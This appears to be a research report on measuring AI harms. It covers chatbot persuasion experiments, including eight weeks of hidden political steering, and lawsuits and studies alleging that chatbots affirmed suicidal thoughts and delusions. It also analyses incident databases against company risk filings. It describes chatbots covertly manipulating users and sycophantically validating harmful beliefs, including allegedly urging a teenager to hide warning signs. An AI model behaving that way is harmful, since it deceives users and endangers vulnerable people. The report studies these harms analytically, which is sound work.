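The study's measure of success counts every change of mind toward the model's goal, including those produced by good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that the finance chatbot may have done well partly because a conversation helped people understand the technical details better than cards could, in which case some of the highest numbers in the table reflect learning.

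The researchers could have subtracted the effect of honest conversation if another control group had talked with a chatbot that stated its goal openly and used only accurate arguments. The non-explicit steering condition comes close, but its model hid its goal and still used some manipulative tactics.

The study also does not show that anyone ended up worse off. A participant who moved imaginary money into the stable fund may have made a wise choice. The researchers could not ethically talk people into real losses, so the funds and supplements were fictitious and no one risked more than a few dollars. People might resist more when their savings are at stake, or a manipulator might work harder and choose more vulnerable targets. King notes that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

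In the biology trial with novices, the researchers could see whether a participant had produced a virus. Researchers studying manipulation can see that a person's answer changed, but they have no equally direct way to tell whether the person reasoned badly or will regret the change.

### Political persuasion through facts

Experiments on politics suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The strongest model moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

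The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more effective than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although such targeting is often the main fear about AI persuasion.

But many of the factual claims were wrong. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 percent were accurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

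This kind of influence is hard to classify. A model that offers evidence looks like a rational persuader, but nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. Whether the false claims amount to manipulation depends on whether anyone misrepresented the facts deliberately, which is hard to judge when the speaker is a language model. The eight cues in Google DeepMind's study do not include ordinary factual errors, so a chatbot could persuade someone with dozens of false statistics and still score very low on that measure. A rule against false claims would protect users from deception, but the fabrication test suggests it might do little to reduce a chatbot's political influence.

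An experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. It involved more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland (e-mc2.gr, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). In the US part, held before the 2024 election, about six minutes of conversation moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points on a 100-point scale (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). Here too, claims presented as facts mattered more than psychological tricks (Science Media Centre Spain, *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

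Opinions are themselves a proxy if the concern is what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures.

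The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a test that measured only changes of opinion would have missed much of it. These people probably were not harmed, though. Getting supporters to act is a normal part of campaigning, and the experiment does not show that they signed against their own interests.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, people were paid to have a persuasive conversation or one that the researchers had steered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the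 subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and it did not reveal its purpose. Other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by about 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

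The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic related to work and money and had paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had encountered the subject. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site, but 40 percent of participants still never encountered basic income.

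Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. For people who heard the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a hidden attempt and 212 in the open one, so the hidden attempt left out most of the detail that makes chatbots persuasive.

Timing exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as effects did in the 2025 UK experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of hidden persuasion. This comparison is rough because the issues and countries differ.

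The hidden version also had a drawback for whoever deployed it, because participants rated that chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could push harder, but more users would notice. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. They did not test a model trained to persuade, which a company could also build.

### Elections through 2026

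A chatbot's influence on an election depends on how many voters it reaches and how much it persuades each one. Suppose 1 percent of voters had an open conversation that moved 21 percent of them to one side. That side would gain about 0.2 percentage points, enough to change only a very close result. For a gain of 2 points, the chatbot would have to reach about 10 percent of voters. These estimates are generous because they assume that votes for candidates are as easy to change as opinions on an unfamiliar policy and that the effect lasts until election day.

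During the 2026 US midterms, some voters started these conversations themselves by asking AI to research their ballots and help them choose, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Such requests were a small part of chatbot use. In the last week of September, about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people mostly want information, and that they ask for more of it as an election approaches.

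These figures make a large effect on the midterms less plausible, but they cover only one company's chatbot and measure use, not votes. Campaigns have also found a way to reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. If many voters reply, the shortage of openings that limited the hidden chatbot would matter less.

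Chatbots can also affect a vote without persuading anyone. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong as well as recommending candidates. The harm from wrong voting facts is much easier to specify than manipulation. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong registration deadline and she misses the real one, she loses her vote. The baseline is what would have happened if the chatbot had given her the correct date. A tester can compare the chatbot's answers with the official rules in every state.

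The harm at the other extreme is to the public as a whole. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Google DeepMind's study gives this concern some support, because it found that casting doubt on sources such as the news media was among the tactics associated with more belief change. But trust in institutions also changes for many other reasons, and some distrust is justified, so measuring the harm would require first deciding how much trust people ought to have.

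### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

The field experiment partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A test before release can show how persuasive a model is once a conversation begins, but not how often such conversations will happen. A developer that monitors its service can look for accounts that send thousands of political messages, a possible sign of an influence operation.

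Monitoring fails, however, when manipulators run the model on their own computers, because the developer cannot see the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a leading commercial model of the time. Testing before release is therefore especially important for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back.

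Users also can't rely on a company's monitoring if the company itself is doing the steering. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, but a subtler change might not be. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion still has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers had started to favour one side.

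## Chatbot conversations about suicide and delusion: a harm found after release

In the manipulation experiments, researchers gave a chatbot a goal and measured how much it influenced people. A chatbot without such a goal can still affect someone who confides in it every day, for example by agreeing with his worst thoughts. Developers expected some users to mention suicide, but they didn't learn how well their safeguards worked over months of conversation until after release. Bereaved families drew public attention to the problem by suing. In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents hold the company responsible, but no court has yet decided whether they are right.

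### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that within a few months ChatGPT became their son Adam's closest confidant and affirmed whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam showed him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also allegedly gave him information about suicide methods.

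The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It stored intimate details about him, imitated human empathy, mirrored his emotions and was available at any hour. They argue that OpenAI chose these features to make users dependent and knew the features would endanger minors without safeguards. Carrier Management (2025) reported that, besides damages, the family wants a court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse to answer questions about methods of self-harm and warn users about dependency.

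*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that, by the family's figures, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is right, the software detected the danger, and the failure lay in what the company had arranged to happen after a message was flagged.

The complaint compares ChatGPT with a trusted person, who might have encouraged Adam to get professional help. Calling a product's design defective suggests a different baseline, the same chatbot with better safeguards. OpenAI's defence relies on a comparison with Adam's life without ChatGPT.

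### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. The company also argued, among other points, that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case.

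The company also argues that Adam misused the product. Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that its terms prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI claims protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what other people post. That law is an awkward fit because ChatGPT generated the replies the family objects to.

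The 100 referrals matter, but they do not refute the family's claim, since a chatbot can recommend a help line in one reply and cause harm in the next. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaches its safeguards. The post does not discuss Adam's conversations, but it weakens the argument that his use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm.

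Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are the company's stronger argument, because they make it harder to know whether he would have died anyway. But they do not rule out liability. California courts generally ask whether a product was a substantial factor in a death, which does not require it to be the only cause, and a chatbot can make things worse for someone already at risk.

### Where the cases stand

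In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one court could manage them. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which paused all the cases until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July lawyers for the families said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

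Google and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits brought by the families of teenagers (Fortune, 2026), so those cases will not establish whether the chatbot conversations caused the harm.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 with a different theory of harm. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Under this theory, the victim is anyone who relied on those claims, and the baseline for comparison is a customer who knew the risks. The states might therefore win without proving why any particular person died. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

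Some of the private suits concern delusions, false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). A state court is considering whether the chatbot contributed to her killing, and a federal court is considering whether it contributed to his suicide. OpenAI wanted the federal case to wait, but in April 2026 the judge let it proceed because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal, 2026). The same conversations could have contributed to one death without contributing to the other.

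### Competing explanations

**The chatbot reinforces beliefs.** Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like agreement, so a model can become sycophantic, flattering people and affirming what they think. If this is the main cause, people randomly assigned to a less agreeable model should end up less convinced of their false or hopeless beliefs. A rougher test is whether crises among heavy users became less common after OpenAI changed its default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, after allowing for other changes at the time.

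**Safeguards weaken in long conversations.** A tester can check this by sending the same message after five earlier messages and after 500, then comparing the replies. Length is the problem if only the later reply is dangerous, but if both are, the model was unsafe from the start.

**The chatbot may replace contact with other people.** Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may stop calling friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. If so, contact with other people should fall after heavy use begins and recover after heavy use stops. Diaries started before the first conversation would show the order of events better than a survey taken after a crisis.

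**People in distress use chatbots more.** Loneliness or illness may come first and explain both the heavy use and the harm that follows. If so, distress should already be high before use increases, and randomly assigning people more time with a chatbot should not harm them.

These explanations can all be true of one person. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness could explain why he raised the subject, and the replies could still have made him worse. Counting messages would not distinguish the effects of his illness from those of the replies. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after using ChatGPT, and his father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three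 sessions. That count shows how prominent the idea was, but not whether Mathias or the chatbot kept returning to it.

### What the studies found

The largest early experiment was a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

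People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and they socialised less. This is equally consistent with displacement and with distress coming first, because participants chose how much to use it. The evidence about the type of conversation is firmer because that was randomly assigned. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, though they tended to reduce dependence. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

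The experimental evidence for reinforcement is better, at least for ordinary beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly. The experiments show that agreement alone can strengthen a belief, though beliefs about a personal conflict are very different from delusions.

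*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort users' view of reality or otherwise take over their judgement. In some of these, Claude validated users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. The researchers could read what Claude wrote but could not see what happened to the users.

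*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later. But she had also been taking prescription stimulants and sleeping very little before she first fell ill, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

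A case report cannot show how common such episodes are. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search of the records of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish psychiatric service. The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because a case was counted only if a doctor asked or heard about the chatbot use and wrote it down. It could also be lower, because a chatbot mentioned in the notes may not have caused the harm. Other patients seemed to benefit from chatbots, for example by using them for company.

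### Why none of this settles one death

Suicide is too rare for a trial of this size to measure. In the United States, about 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which works out to about 0.01 expected deaths among 981 people over four weeks. A trial would need roughly 170,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. Researchers therefore measure loneliness or suicidal thoughts as proxies, but most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

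Even a perfect trial would give only an average effect. Suppose it found that heavy chatbot use raised annual suicides from 10 to 15 per 100,000 people, and suppose that chatbots prevented none. Chatbots would then have caused five of every 15 suicides among heavy users, but nobody could tell which five. If chatbots also talked some people out of suicide, the same rise would mean they had caused more than five of the 15.

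Lawyers in the Raine case have evidence that no experiment would provide, including the full, timestamped chat history. This evidence could show whether Adam's plans changed soon after particular replies, and what he told other people. A jury can reach a reasonable conclusion from such evidence, as juries do about medical errors, but that conclusion would apply only to Adam and would not measure how chatbots affect people in general.

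### Finding people at risk among a million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The families' lawyers cite over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.15 percent would be about a million people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect on the count.

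If 1,500 of 1,000,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, it produces 9,985 false alarms. Only about 12 percent of the 11,335 people it flags would then be people who show those signs.

A stricter setting might catch 60 percent and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the rest. It would find 900 people and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 600 people instead of 150.

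Human reviewers could sort the true alarms from the false ones, but if each of the 11,335 flagged users took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 1,900 hours a week. For 700 million users, it would require about 33,000 full-time reviewers. They would be reading private conversations, most of them from people who were not planning suicide.

### What an alarm justifies

The first setting produces about 7.4 false alarms for every true one. A response is therefore worth making if, on average, it helps a correctly flagged person more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a wrongly flagged one.

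Showing someone a help line easily meets that condition. ChatGPT refers users in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line. A novelist researching a character loses a few seconds reading the message, and it can also be useful to someone the detector flagged wrongly who is unhappy for another reason.

Sending the police would mean visits to 9,985 people who had shown no explicit signs of planning suicide. A visit can frighten someone, reveal a private conversation to the household or end in detention. Users who expected police visits might also stop mentioning suicide, which would make the detector less useful. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might refer cases in which someone threatened others. Fortune (2025) contrasted doctors, who can have a high-risk patient held against their will, with chatbots,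 which mostly refer the person to a hotline. But a doctor has usually met the patient and can ask more questions before doing so.

Alerting a relative lies between these responses. It could have mattered a great deal for Adam, whose parents say they did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. The same alert could endanger a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home. OpenAI said it was considering letting users choose a contact in advance whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. This would avoid some of that danger, because the user knows which relative is safe, but it would not cover people who never name anyone.

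### Laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws to deal with this harm. It covers "companion chatbots", defined by their ability to give human-like answers and meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A general-purpose assistant can meet this definition even if its developer never offered it as a companion. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. The EU AI Act's high-risk list, by contrast, depends mainly on a system's intended purpose.

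An operator must have and publish a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law, under which the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

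If ChatGPT had already directed Adam to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI claims, the referral duty might have changed little for him. The duty to prevent harmful content more directly addresses what his parents allege went wrong. The reminders apply to long sessions, but someone can become dependent on a chatbot by using it for an hour every night.

From July 2027, operators must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will not show how many people called, and a rise in it could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that the detector produces more false alarms.

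### Company safeguards and the evidence for them

| Safeguard | Explanation it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to agree less | The chatbot reinforces beliefs | Users may prefer a model that flatters them |
| Sending distressed users to a more careful model | Safeguards weaken | Works only if the software notices the distress |
| Break reminders | The chatbot displaces people | Easy to ignore |
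| Help lines and trusted contacts | People arrive in distress | The person or the contact has to act |
| Barring minors | All of them, for minors | Needs reliable age checks and removes any benefit |

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they apply safety rules more consistently. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. Character.AI went further and barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025.

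The published evidence mostly concerns the chatbot's replies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65 percent the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's standards. In a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations on the subject, automated graders found that 91 percent of the updated model's replies met the standards, up from 77 percent for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

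These are substantial improvements, though OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so even experts differ somewhat on what makes a good answer. Outside tests have had limits too. One study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, which Fortune covered when the Raines sued, looked only at single exchanges, so it could not detect safeguards that fail after hundreds of messages. OpenAI reported that its newest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations.

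OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries in everyday chats, which suggests that the safeguard makes ordinary chats little worse.

A company could test whether a safeguard prevents suicide attempts by introducing it for randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else and comparing how many people in each group needed emergency care. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect even a modest effect. But it would need hospital records, which it does not have, and the consent of users who may have confided in a chatbot because they did not want anyone else to know.

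## Incident records: which harms are counted and which are missed

Unlike the chatbot cases, most AI harms never reach a court, so researchers rely on public databases that collect news reports and other accounts of incidents. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Developers have little reason to contribute. As Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, a company that admits to a problem may face legal and financial trouble.

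People who keep these records also disagree about what belongs in them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incident" as its first finding.

### Three ways to classify an event

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed its framework while classifying about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements for an AI harm: an entity, harm or potential harm that it experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, a company or a place. AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. This is the but-for test from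 the case of Bob's crash. The test excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

CSET separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as distress or unequal treatment. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, so fans missed the action. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this harmed anyone.

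The framework also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen. CSET records a "harm event" if a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, and a "harm issue" if the junction is empty. The annotators dropped this distinction for intangible harm because the two were harder to tell apart and news reports often lacked the necessary detail.

The OECD's definition is broader. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses are hazards. The definition of an incident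 does not require a comparison with what would have happened without the system.

According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types, grouped in seven domains. Researchers can use these types to label the kind of harm an event involved, but they need a separate definition to decide whether any harm occurred.

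### A search change in Turkey

An incident that Allmendinger and colleagues discuss shows how these schemes differ. Changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. One of the sites, Gazete Duvar, announced in March 2025 that it was closing. It blamed both Google's changes and inflation (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025, *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes*). Google said it would never manipulate search results to promote or disadvantage a viewpoint.

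| Scheme | What the classifier must decide | Result for the search change |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Would the harm have happened if the system had behaved differently? | The lost income is a tangible harm if the change caused it. The closure counts only if Gazete Duvar would otherwise have survived inflation. |
| OECD | Did the system directly or indirectly lead to a listed harm? | The lost income is harm to property. The closure can count as an indirect result. |
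| MIT | Which of the 24 types fits best? | At least three types are plausible. |

Under the MIT scheme, a classifier could choose damage to the shared information environment, because readers lost access to independent news. Another could choose the concentration of power, because one company's decision affected so many outlets. A third could choose the devaluation of skilled work, because the International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom group, complained that sites copying original investigations were outranking the outlets that had done the reporting (IPI's *Letter to Google urging action on algorithmic impact on independent media*).

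Many events involve several harms. CSET cites a Dutch fraud detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Families fell into debt when their payments stopped, and the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. CSET can record both the financial loss and the discrimination, but a researcher who assigns each incident only one MIT type has to leave one out.

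### Matching 9,001 incidents to company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies warn of AI harms before they happen. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, a standard known as financial materiality. These filings are among the few public records in which companies have to describe the risks of their AI.

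The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or used the systems involved. In 6,771 of the incidents, none of the companies involved filed with the SEC. The study therefore leaves out OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Another 329 incidents lacked a suitable filing before or after the event.

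For the remaining 1,901 incidents, the researchers checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They also counted a company's own report of the incident as post-incident disclosure.

| Category | Disclosed before | Disclosed after | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
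| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, which include security flaws, false information and unreliable performance. They did so for only 2 percent of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information environment, large-scale disinformation or surveillance, and the concentration of power. The difference also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 66 percent of its system failures but for none of its social system harms.

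Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed an average of 29 percent of social system harms in advance, compared with 1 percent in the actual data, so luck does not explain the gap.

Disclosure has improved for most harms, but barely for social system harms. The share of all incidents that companies missed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, as they added AI risks to their filings after ChatGPT's release. For social system harms, the share was 99 percent before 2024 and 96 percent afterwards.

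Companies seldom seem to have added these risks because of their own incidents. On 972 occasions, a company disclosed a type of risk it had not disclosed before, and only 6 percent of these disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Just 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its description of the risk to mention the incident's technology, product or harm.

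A vague warning is also enough for a match. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The study counts this incident as covered because Alphabet had already warned that its AI might "give rise to risks related to harmful content". An investor reading that warning would not have learned what the chatbot could do. Alphabet repeated the warning in its next annual filing without mentioning the incident.

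### How language models coded the records

The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label every incident with a risk type, a victim, the companies involved and the level at which the harm arose. The model followed written rules and had to support each label with an exact quotation from the source. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and the researchers themselves resolved disagreements between the two.

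They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If two coders agree on 92 percent of cases and would be expected to agree on 20 percent by chance, κ is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

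The two models' agreement on risk types was between 0.88 and 0.90 across three runs. They agreed less on who had deployed a system, with values from 0.66 to 0.84. A human coder checked Opus 5.5's labels for 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, and the kappas were 0.92 and 0.89 respectively.

These are good results, but agreement between two models from the same developer could partly reflect shared mistakes. The human check is more informative, but it covered only 100 incidents. If those resembled the matched ones, about nine would have been social system harms, the category behind the study's most striking result. People classified the incidents for CSET's own dataset, with two annotators for each case and peer review afterwards, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

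The researchers also tested whether filings with a matching risk type described the same kind of harm as the incident. Opus 5.5 and another model, Claude Fable 5.1, compared 94 covered incidents with the relevant passages, and each found a real match in 89 cases. But Opus 5.5 judged that 43 of those passages were about a different system or about the company's AI in general, as in Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

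### What happens with coarser categories

The 24 types are only one way to classify risks, so Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with broader categories. They first used the seven domains, counting a risk as disclosed if the company had mentioned anything in the same domain. They then counted it as disclosed if the company had mentioned any AI harm at all.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
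|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
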